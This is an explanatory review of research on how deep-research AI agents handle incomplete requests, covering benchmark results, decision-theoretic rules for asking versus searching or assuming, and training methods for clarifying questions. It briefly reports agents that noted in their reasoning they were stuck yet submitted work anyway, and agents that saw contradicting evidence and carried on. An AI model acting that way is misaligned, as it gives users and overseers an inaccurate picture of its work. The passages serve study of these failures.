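These figures do not cover ResearchQA, which does not support a separate evaluation of citations, so DR Tulu's fall there from 0.791 to 0.294 has no matching citation figure. On the other two benchmarks, where the comparison is possible, DR Tulu's score fell by 36% and 44% under full reduction while its citation precision stayed level. Tongyi's answers contain no explicit citations, so the citation results come from two agents.

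Wen and colleagues found no significant decline, even though they did not correct these tests for the number of comparisons, which made a decline easier to detect. The tests may have missed a fall of two or three points, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the fall in the rubric scores.

About half of the documents DR Tulu cited did not support its claims, and leaving details out of the request did not noticeably raise that share. A user who checked the citations would therefore have found about as many faults in a report that answered the wrong question as in one that answered the right one.

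### Asking, assuming and not noticing

The agents' instructions did not mention that a query might be incomplete. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Wen and colleagues read roughly 190 responses to reduced queries and sorted them into three categories adapted from Su and Cardie (2026). In "ask", the agent asks the user a question instead of answering. In "assume", it recognizes the gap, states an interpretation and answers on that basis. In "unaware", it answers with no visible sign of having noticed the gap. GPT-5.4 mini then labeled all the responses, and its labels on the sample agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.92.

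For the fully reduced queries, the percentages of runs in each category, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Benchmark and agent | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResearchQA** | | | |
| DR Tulu | under 1 | 13 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| Tongyi | 1 | 6 | 93 |
| **ScholarQA-Bench** | | | |
| DR Tulu | 1 | 13 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| Tongyi | under 1 | 16 | 84 |
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | |
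| DR Tulu | 1 | 51 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 33 | 55 |
| Tongyi | 2 | 18 | 80 |

The agents asked questions even less often when only one kind of detail was missing. GPT-5.4 asked in up to 9.5% of runs, Tongyi in up to 4.4% and DR Tulu almost never. "Unaware" describes only what the agent wrote, and models may recognize an ambiguity without showing it, as the title of Su and Cardie's paper suggests.

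DR Tulu's training gave it little chance to learn that asking the user a question can be the right move, which helps explain why it doesn't ask. Shao and colleagues gave it four actions: think, use a tool, answer and cite. None of these is for consulting the user. They first trained it on examples from stronger models, discarding any that contained no final answer. In later training, it earned a small reward for the form of its output, half for giving an answer and the rest for including a citation and a search query. The filter that chose its practice questions also gave lower scores to requests with an "underspecified" scope.

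Asking could not have helped in this experiment because nobody was there to reply. In *LifeSearch* (2026), another benchmark for deep research, newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes asked follow-up questions, got no reply and ended the run without a report. A similar problem may have lowered GPT-5.4's score on the fully reduced ResearchQA queries. If the 18% of runs in which it asked a question scored zero, the other runs averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.215 overall. Most of its loss would remain with those runs excluded, but a sensible question would have received the same score as the worst possible report.

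Stating an assumption did not seem to help either. Wen and colleagues pooled results from all agents and benchmarks. In three of the four conditions, scores fell further in runs that stated an assumption than in runs that seemed unaware.

This does not show that stating assumptions does harm, because the two groups of runs dealt with different questions, and an agent is more likely to notice a gap when the gap is large. Wen and colleagues themselves suggest that when an agent noticed no gap, enough of the question may have remained for a plausible guess. A proper test would give the same incomplete questions to the same agent twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions and once without.

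The labels cover only the reduced queries, so they don't show how often a model states assumptions when the query is complete. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated assumptions in 38% of runs even when only a preference was missing, but it may do so habitually with broad tasks, whether or not they lack anything. The rubric score also leaves out one benefit of stating an assumption. A reader who wanted something else and sees "this report covers bleeding from the lungs" in the first paragraph can stop and ask again.

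### How the searches changed

The search logs offer some evidence of how a missing detail leads to a different report. Wen and colleagues took several of their indicators from Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, who had analyzed 14 million search requests that agents sent to an open search service. One indicator sorts each step from one search query to the next into four types:

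- **Specialization** adds a constraint, for example by going from apples to the nutritional value of green apples.
- **Generalization** removes a constraint.
- **Exploration** turns to another facet of the same topic, such as recipes instead of nutritional value.
- **Repetition** searches for the same thing in other words.

With fully reduced queries, all three agents switched between facets of a topic more and dug into any one of them less than they did with complete queries. Each search also returned more documents that the agent had not retrieved before, and the last query of a run was further in meaning from the first. Wen and colleagues call this distance "query drift", but it does not measure drift from the user's request, so an agent that misreads the request at the start and sticks to that reading would show very little.

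Another indicator traces each word of a search query to where it first appeared: the user's request, an earlier search query or a retrieved document. Words found in none of these count as untraced and presumably come from what the model learned in training. Suppose an agent has only the question about tranexamic acid and bleeding, and its first search is "nebulized tranexamic acid hemoptysis trial". The drug's name comes from the user, but "hemoptysis", the medical term for coughing up blood, is untraced, and it is also the word that takes the report away from tonsils.

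Reduced queries lowered the share of words traced to the user's request and, in most cases, raised the share of untraced words. Removing the scope raised the untraced share more consistently than making terms vague, and removing preferences made no significant difference. Wen and colleagues infer that agents fill gaps with what they learned in training, which may not match what the user has in mind.

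Part of this shift, however, comes from the method, because a shorter request contains fewer words for a search query to match. The word "tonsillectomy" in a query would count as the user's if the request was complete, but as untraced if the agent had correctly guessed the topic from an incomplete request. The indicator therefore cannot distinguish good guesses from bad ones. *SearchAtlas* (2026) provides some separate support for the inference. In its analysis of 1,350 search runs on questions with known answers, runs that kept closer to the question's constraints and relied less on prior knowledge were more likely to end in a correct answer.

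The agents did not make up for the missing details by drawing more search terms from what they read. Ning and colleagues measure this by the share of new search terms that appear in documents the agent has already retrieved. That share averaged 54% in their logs. With fully reduced queries, it did not rise for any of the three agents, and it fell for DR Tulu and Tongyi even though they retrieved more new documents.

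Wen and colleagues propose that a high share of untraced words could warn an agent during a run that its request is incomplete. That would require knowing what share is normal. In Ning and colleagues' logs, nearly half of the new terms came from outside the retrieved documents. A live agent also has no complete version of the request to compare with.

### How much of the loss an agent could avoid

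The experiment causes some of the loss. Once GPT-5.4 mini has deleted "post-tonsillectomy" from the question, even a skilled agent cannot recover it. An expert given only the reduced question might also have written about the lungs. Δ measures the distance between the report and the original need, and an agent can be responsible for only part of that distance.

Measuring that part requires knowing what a competent agent could achieve with the reduced query. One way to find out is to let the agent ask questions. When Pu and colleagues did this on MCP-Atlas, the five models' success rates rose by 11 to 32 percentage points when one piece of information was missing, and by 27 to 42 points when two were, so much of the loss was avoidable. UNDERSPEC-DR doesn't include a test where someone answers the agent's questions, so it cannot show how much of its 0.5-point loss DR Tulu could have recovered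 by asking.

UNDERSPEC-DR includes the cases that Pu and colleagues filtered out, in which the shortened request is a valid task of its own, such as a question about tranexamic acid for bleeding in general. This makes the experiment much more relevant to the manager's survey, but an excellent answer to the question the agent received may still score low. Scoring each answer against q′ as well as q would identify these cases. An answer that did well on q′ but badly on q would be a clear intent failure, while one that did badly on both would be a poor answer. The steady citation precision makes an intent failure more likely, but it measures only the sourcing, not the quality of the whole answer.

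An agent that cannot ask the user questions could also cover several readings of the request in one report. This would probably raise its rubric score, because an answer gains points for each item it covers and loses none for irrelevant material. In Yifei and colleagues' tests, Perplexity's agent covered 76% of the rubric when they asked for about 250 words and 85% when they set no limit and the answers grew to 1,400 words. But a reader who had only one reading in mind might not welcome extra pages on the others. The limit of 15 tool calls per run may also have prevented the agents from looking into alternative readings. A higher limit might raise the scores for reduced queries somewhat, though an agent cannot learn which reading the user had in mind from more searching alone.

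*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment on other kinds of task, similarly found that agents can finish a task while missing requirements that the request omits or leaves unclear. It covered 20,160 runs of 48 computer tasks, with five models and four kinds of surrounding software. When the goal was missing or unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When a constraint was missing or unclear, such as a rule against opening certain files, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that drop is unavoidable too, since an agent cannot knowingly obey a rule it hasn't been told.

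Huang and colleagues also estimated the results if every agent that asked for clarification had received the complete task. Many unfinished tasks would have succeeded, but most of the broken constraints would still have been broken, probably because the agents had seldom asked in those runs. An agent can keep working when a constraint is missing, while a missing goal can stop it. The manager's request resembles a task with a missing constraint, because an agent can write a complete survey without meeting a problem that would prompt it to ask a question.

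Wen and colleagues needed to see every search step, so they left out closed commercial products. Several of those products ask questions or show a plan before they start, so an incomplete request may harm their reports less than it did in these tests. Fan and colleagues studied the clarifying questions that Alibaba's Qwen asks its users and found that better questions correlated with better reports. This doesn't show that the questions improved the reports, because some requests may make both easier to write.

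## Deciding whether to ask, search further or assume

In most of the runs with fully reduced queries that Wen and colleagues examined, the agent answered with no sign of having noticed that a detail was missing. An agent that does notice can ask the user, search for the detail, or assume an answer and carry on. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to assume correctly, how much harm a wrong assumption would do, and how much trouble a question would cause the user.

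### What an answer is worth

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, measures the benefit of asking as the value of information. This is the expected outcome when the agent knows the user's intent before acting, minus the expected outcome of the best single action without knowing it:

VoI = E[ max U(a, θ) ] − max E[ U(a, θ) ]

Here θ is the user's intent, a is an action such as writing a certain report, and U(a, θ) is the action's value to a user with that intent. E is the average over possible intents, weighted by probability, and "max" means choosing the best action.

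Suppose an agent receives the product manager's request and thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants a survey of academic methods and a 40% chance that they want a comparison of commercial products. The right report is worth 100 points to the manager, and the wrong one is worth 20 because some of the background is still useful. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 points for the survey and 52 for the comparison. Knowing which report the manager wants would guarantee 100 points, a gain of 32 over writing the survey. The agent should therefore ask if the interruption would lose the manager fewer than 32 points.

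Another option is a report that covers both readings and is worth 70 whichever one the manager has in mind. It beats guessing by 2 points, so the value of an answer falls to 100 − 70 = 30. If the probability p of the survey rose above 62.5%, guessing would be better again, because its expected value, 20 + 80p, would exceed 70.

The value of asking depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong and how much worse the wrong report would be. If there is a 95% chance that the manager wants the survey, guessing yields 96 points on average, so an answer adds only 4. An answer also adds only 4 at the original 60% if the wrong report is worth 90, since 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. The agent is then as unsure as before, but either report would serve the manager well.

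Real answers are also less reliable than the formula assumes. If the manager misunderstands the question one time in ten and so picks the wrong report, asking yields an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. That is 22 points more than the combined report, before any deduction for interrupting the manager.

### Estimating the value with a language model

No agent starts with a table of probabilities and points. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate them. The model gives each possible intent a probability, predicts how the user might answer a candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities for each answer. The value of a question q is

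VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(y) − V

where V is the expected value of the best action now, p(y) is the probability of answer y, and V(y) is the expected value of the best action after that answer. The agent subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts.

The framework weighs how ambiguous the request is, how serious a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands from the user. To test whether an agent responds to higher stakes, Dong and colleagues mixed two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, while diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients earned 10. In an example where each question carried the same penalty in both games, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence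 would have stopped.

The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the mixed game. For each cost, the researchers tried nine settings of the competing rules and reported the best, an advantage a deployed agent wouldn't have.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best competing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until confident enough) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until confident enough) |
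| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until confident enough) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The value-of-information rule was outperformed when the penalty for asking questions was high, and at a penalty of 0.20 it did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

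In these experiments the agent chose from fixed lists of actions and questions, but a deep-research agent has to generate the possible interpretations of the request itself. If it leaves out commercial products, it gives the academic survey a probability of 100% and calculates that asking has no value.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. In their method, a language model proposes possible intents in ordinary words and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. They tested it on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user's preferences. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better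 than an assistant that always asked.

### Gaps that a search can close

The agent can look up some missing details, such as prices on vendors' websites. But only the manager knows whether they want prices, unless they mentioned it in an earlier conversation or an uploaded document. Searching the web won't settle that, though it may show the agent that there is something to ask about.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching existing records and asking a person. In their running example, an agent handles a purchase without knowing the longest delivery time its manager would accept. The detail is in the records of earlier orders with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. If it isn't, every search fails. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

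q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the detail is on record, that the first k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the detail is not on record or because they miss it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30, the second with 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21 and the third with 0.075 / 0.55 ≈ 0.14. The probability falls because each failure makes it more likely that the detail is not on record.

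Suppose each search carries a penalty of 2 points and each question a penalty of 10, and ignore delays. A successful search makes the question unnecessary, so the first search, with a 0.30 chance of success, saves an average of 0.30 × 10 = 3 points. The second saves about 2.1 and the third about 1.4. The third saves less than its 2-point penalty, so the agent should search twice and then ask if neither search succeeds.

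Wang and colleagues also count the cost of delay and separate the fee for interrupting someone from the cost of their answer. In one example, each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half of the time. With the same p and α as before, an agent that has no other work to do should follow these thresholds:

| Fee for interrupting | When to ask |
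|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

The agent can keep searching after it has asked. In this example, it should continue until five searches have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In another of their examples, adding one unit of such work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, although the agent behaved optimally in both cases. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

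People increasingly run several agents at once, so one agent's question can delay another's. Wang and colleagues give an example with two tasks. Task A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that its missing detail is on record. Task B is less urgent, and there is only a 10% chance that its missing detail is on record. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives and its missing detail is certainly not on record, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search would free the person for the third task. No priority score calculated from each task alone can produce both orders.

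The paper's own policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it cost 18% less on average than always asking, and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Its advantage over a policy in which agents ignore one another grew from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48.

They also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks in sets of four. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, agents that ignored one another asked four questions per set and never searched. Under the pairwise policy, they asked 3.0 questions and made 3.6 searches per set, which lowered costs by 11%. The 11% is an average over only ten sets, and the savings varied widely.

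The model leaves out acting on a guess, which is the option deep-research agents choose most often. It also assumes that a successful search always returns the right requirement and that the agent can tell it is right.

### Searching for what only the user knows

An agent may keep searching for a detail that no source contains. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests for this. It has 211 multi-step questions, mainly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities. The researchers created these by weakening some of the details in complete questions with verifiable answers.

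One question was originally about a game by the developer Pathea that had won a particular bronze prize. In the weakened version, the game only "won an award", which is true of both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue to the next step without any sign of error. If the agent asks a well-targeted question, a simulated user names the prize.

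Tao and colleagues sorted the agents' behavior at each ambiguity by strategy. These averages cover nine models and the 146 ambiguities that all nine reached:

| Strategy | Ambiguities passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Searching and then asking was the most successful strategy for every model, but the models used it on only 23% to 55% of the ambiguities. They almost never asked before searching.

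In eight of the nine models, guesses made after many searches were right less often than guesses made after few, by 0.3 to 12 percentage points. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent that searches repeatedly has often already found several candidates and picks one instead of asking. The comparison doesn't prove that extra searching does harm, because the agents chose their own strategies and probably searched more when the ambiguity was harder. The test behind the 93.4% also favored asking, because the researchers made sure that a single clue could resolve each ambiguity. Still, more searching could not have revealed which prize the user had in mind.

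The losses add up over a run because about 40% of the questions contain three ambiguities. If the outcomes were independent, an agent with a 56.5% chance of getting past each ambiguity would get past all three 18% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent with a 93.4% chance. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, correctly answered 43% of the ambiguous questions and 71% of the questions without ambiguity.

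The agents often found it easier to spot a false fact in a request, because the sources contradicted it, than to notice that a description fitted several things or that a criterion was missing. In one question, "top three" beer festivals could mean the top three in the world, which leads to Munich, or in China, which leads to Harbin. The manager's request is one of the harder cases, because no source contradicts it.

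### Why agents seldom ask

Failure to notice ambiguity doesn't seem to fully explain why models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same 1,000 questions in two ways. Most models correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when told to judge whether each one was ambiguous, but they almost always just answered when told to answer. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

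These figures may overstate how much ambiguity the models recognized, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. But the models did have some doubts that they didn't express when answering.

When Su and Cardie added passages from Wikipedia, the models asked clarifying questions even less often, perhaps because the passages made the question look answerable. Research agents may have the same problem, since they read such passages throughout a run. The models also attributed ambiguity to missing scope much less often than people did, and scope was the detail that participants in Wen and colleagues' study most often left out.

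Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, since human raters reward answers that seem helpful. They didn't test this, but the value-of-information formula also suggests training as a cause. A complete request has only one possible reading, so asking the user a question has drawbacks and no benefit. An agent trained only on complete requests will therefore do best if it never asks.

Benchmarks can create a similar incentive even when requests are incomplete, because a lucky guess scores as well as a correct choice made after asking the user. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents pick items on websites for a user, with images from the user's point of view. Four models had a total of 78 successful runs on ambiguous tasks. In 69 of those runs, the request still had at least two possible readings when the agent made its choice. The user's answer to a question had resolved the ambiguity in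 only three of the 78.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps each. To avoid rewarding guesses, they discarded any task that agents could often solve without asking. Agents can usually see a gap only once they start to work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

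Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the missing information, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The falls are this steep partly because the test requires an agent to obtain every missing detail to pass.

OpenAI's models rarely noticed the gaps. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

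Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, but the result supports the view that agents seldom ask because nobody has trained them to.

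Agents that get better at doing tasks may not get better at recognizing when to refuse or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could tell apart two nearly identical tasks, one that it should do and one where it should refuse or ask, for instance because a detail is missing or the sources conflict. In one example, a user wants a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law, and the file is labeled 2024, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

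Across 17 models and 263 pairs, agents handled 81% of the first kind of task correctly and 59% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Models that could do a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on its counterpart. When a problem emerged only during the run, the agent had seen the evidence and carried on in 74% of the failures. Liu and colleagues found that agents held back about as often on requests for information as on tasks that changed something, such as sending an email.

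The effect of more reasoning is unclear. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less as their reasoning effort increased. In DiscoBench, however, Doubao detected 47% of the ambiguities at high effort and 37% at medium effort. The studies used different models and tasks, so the two results can both be true.

Some of the newest models ask clarifying questions more often. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

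### The cost of asking too much

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily uncover more of what the user left out. Of the 609 questions the models asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Answers can also mislead the model. In the 9% of cases where the simulated user's answer conflicted with the task, the average score was 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the other answers.

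*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, results often leveled off or got worse as agents asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Trinh and colleagues therefore measure both precision and recall. Precision P is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall R is the share of gaps that the questions close. Ask-F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). If an agent asks 50 questions, and the four that address a real gap close four of the five gaps, its precision is 8%, its recall is 80%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

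A test also needs to include complete requests, so that it can catch unnecessary questions. The model in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Other methods that asked about as often could be much worse at judging when a question was necessary.

None of these measures captures how annoying the questions are. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticizes earlier research for treating clarification as effective while overlooking the long, frustrating conversations it can cause.

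### When each policy works best

An agent can learn what the user wants without asking first, by stating an assumption, writing the report and letting the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included this option in their method. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct the assistant, asking first often had no advantage by the method's estimate.

For the manager's request, suppose that a wrong first report loses r points for wasted time, after which the agent writes the right one. If the agent states an assumption that has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 100 − 0.4r. If it asks first, the score is 100 − c, where c is the number of points lost by asking. Stating an assumption is therefore better when 0.4r is less than c. The table compares the policies in four invented situations. Asking loses 10 points, except in the last row, where the delay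 raises the loss to 40 and leaves no time for a second run.

| Situation | Ask first | State an assumption | Cover both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure, wrong run costs 60 | **90** | 76 | 70 |
| 60% sure, wrong run costs 10 | 90 | **96** | 70 |
| 95% sure, wrong run costs 60 | 90 | **97** | 70 |
| 60% sure, user away until the deadline | 60 | 68 | **70** |

The case for asking first is strongest when the possible readings of a request call for different research, no available source shows which one the user meant, and the user can answer easily. The manager's request meets all three conditions.

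Stating an assumption works best when the agent is nearly sure or a mistake is easy to fix, but the user has to notice the assumption. If the manager misses a wrong assumption half of the time and so keeps a report worth 20 points, the value in the second row falls from 96 to 82, which is less than asking would yield. An assumption is therefore much more useful in the first paragraph than in a note at the end, and a plan that the user reads before the run is better still.

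A report on several readings makes sense when the user can't reply in time, or when the readings are few and share most of their sources. It could also help a user who is new to the field. But the 70 points in the example are based on only two readings. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's experiment had more than four on average, and a report that covered them all would leave less than a quarter of its length for the one the user meant.

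## Choosing questions that draw out what the user wants

Once an agent has decided to ask the user something, it has to choose the question. A useful question meets three conditions:

- The user can answer it.
- The answer would change the report.
- A search could not supply the answer.

A good question to ask the product manager is "Do you want to compare commercial products, or understand the research behind them?" The manager can answer at once because they know why they need the report. Their answer isn't on any website, and it affects nearly every search that follows.

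"Should the report focus on single-agent or multi-agent architectures?" would be a wasted question. The manager may not know the difference, and a comparison of prices and data-protection terms would be the same either way. If the manager wanted to know how each product works, the agent could look it up. The question also assumes that the report is about architectures, so a manager who politely picks one would reinforce the misreading.

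Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, use similar conditions to train a model that rewrites research requests. They consider asking about a topic only if the answer varies between users, materially affects the research plan and is not already in the request. In the training examples, the model searches its memory of earlier conversations before asking the user. The trained model asked about a third as many questions as a strong competing method, and the reports based on its rewritten requests scored highest for fit to the user.

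A question about something important is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. In the programming tasks of *Asking What Matters*, the answer to "What is the middleware execution order?" might help an agent repair the software, but the person who reported the fault is unlikely to know it. They can share an error message or their Python version. Similarly, the manager can say which decision the report is for, but perhaps not which technical criteria the comparison should use.

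The researchers rewarded their model for asking questions that were both relevant and answerable, then repeated the training, leaving out one reward at a time. With both rewards, a programming agent that received the answers solved 36.8% of 250 tasks with incomplete descriptions. It solved 32.0% without the relevance reward, 24.4% without the answerability reward, and 22.4% when no questions were asked. But removing the answerability reward lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, so unanswerable questions may not explain the whole drop. In an earlier version of the model, trained only on examples, 38% of the questions were answerable, slightly more than in the finished version, but the agent solved only 24.2% of the tasks with its help.

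Another way to judge a question is by what happens after the user answers. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) does this with simulated users who expect different answers to the same request. Its method ranks a question above a direct response only if asking it leads to the expected answers more often. In a tie, the direct response ranks higher, which discourages unnecessary questions.

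### Clarify-Then-Search: counting recovered facts

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, measured what questions contribute to the result of a search. They started from real queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu, turned them into 518 complete requests, and removed details such as the time, the place or the criteria. Each test then has four steps:

1. The model under test sees only the shortened request and writes one, two or three questions. It writes them all at once, so it cannot adapt the second question to the answer to the first.
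2. An answerer, a language model that sees the complete request, replies using only what that request explicitly states. If the detail isn't there, it replies "unknown".
3. A rewriter, which never sees the complete request, combines the shortened request with the questions and answers.
4. A search agent called WebDancer researches the rewritten request.

Keeping the answerer and the rewriter separate prevents the hidden intent from leaking into the rewritten request. Suppose the complete request is for the best universities in Europe for a master's degree in AI, and the shortened one is "best universities for AI". If the model's only question is about region, the rewriter receives the answer "Europe" and can add that to the request, but not the master's degree. If the rewriter had access to the complete request, it might add the master's degree anyway, and the question about region would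 get credit for the improvement.

To score the result, the researchers first ran WebDancer once on each complete request and had a language model extract facts from the evidence it found. Each fact has a weight w from 1 to 3 for its importance. A model judge then gives the new answer a coverage value s for each fact: 1 if the answer fully states it, 0.5 if an important qualifier is missing, and 0 otherwise. The score is

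100 × Σ w s / Σ w

If three facts have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that covers the first fully, the second partly and the third not at all scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 ≈ 67.

Without questions, the average score was 19.4. With questions, it was higher for every model:

| Model asking the questions | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
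| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

On average across the seven models, the first question added 4.9 points, the second 2.1 and the third 0.5. Most of the benefit went to a minority of requests. With one question, the median score stayed between 19.6 and 25.0, compared with 20.5 with no questions, while the 90th-percentile score rose from 35 to between 46 and 53.

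The size of the gain depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The table's scores come from Baidu's own model, ERNIE. With ERNIE as the judge, one question from GPT-5.2 added 7.0 points. When Huang and colleagues used other models as judges, the same question added 2.1 points with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge. The systems ranked in the same order, so it's fairly safe to conclude that asking helped, though the size of the gain is less certain.

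The target facts come from a single run, and a second run on the same complete request would probably find somewhat different ones. The low scores therefore don't mean that three-quarters of the missing information was impossible to recover.

### Questions that sound sensible but get no answer

When the models asked one question, the answer was "unknown" in 60% to 70% of cases. A common cause was asking about a city, province or other region when the complete request didn't specify one. Gemini's only question was about region in 236 of the 518 cases, Claude's in 148 and Kimi's in 48. The answer to these region questions was "unknown" 75% to 87% of the time.

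Huang and colleagues treat this as a bias toward a type of question that sounds natural on any topic. That bias explains only part of the problem, because their counts imply that the models' other questions also got "unknown" 48% to 66% of the time.

They conclude that the main bottleneck is getting usable information from the user. When models asked more questions, fewer conversations had only "unknown" answers. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 62% with one question to 38% with two and 19% with three. But its score hardly changed, and with three questions it was the second lowest of the seven. ERNIE got no usable answer in 39% of its three-question conversations and still had the highest score. GPT-5.2 may have asked about things that the user had specified but that made little difference to the search. Such questions would meet the first condition for a useful question but not the second.

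The answerer is also stricter than a real person. Someone who asks Baidu about school admissions could probably name their city, even if no version of the request mentions it. The experiment counts a question about the city as wasted because the city is not part of the written intent, but in real use the answer might improve the report. For the manager's request, a question about region would be worth asking only if data-protection law mattered to the comparison, since the same products are sold in many countries.

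### How IntentRL learns what to ask

The models in *Clarify-Then-Search* relied on a prompt to choose their questions. In *IntentRL*, Luo and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose them. They trained it on half of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench and tested it on the other half.

GPT-4.1 creates the "shallow" hidden intents by shortening each request and recording what it removed. One request is for information on the world's top ten insurance companies, a comparison of them on financing, growth and other measures, and a prediction of which two or three will rank highest in future. The short version keeps only the first part, so the comparison and the prediction become hidden intents.

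To produce the "deep" intents, a language model takes the rubric used to score reports on the task and picks out requirements that depend on the user's preferred focus rather than on facts a search could find. For example, if the rubric rewards a report for discussing emerging trends, "I want the report to discuss emerging trends" can become an intent, even though the original request never mentioned them.

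**Building a graph of questions.** Gemini 3 Pro turns the intents into questions with two or three options each, and links each option to the questions that make sense after it. In a graph about several firms' involvement in AI, one question is whether the user cares more about the firms' external activities or their internal strategy. Users who pick internal strategy then choose between strategic direction and staff training, while those who pick external activities choose between investments and products.

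Each path through the graph represents a user with different preferences. The 50 training tasks produced 371 paths, which Gemini wrote out as conversations totaling 2,347 turns.

**Training on prepared conversations.** In the first stage, the model sees part of a conversation and writes the next question. The reward depends on how close the question is to an intent that the graph makes available at that point. Software converts both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures their similarity. The reward is

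R = 2 × similarity + format

The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.8 earns 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 points.

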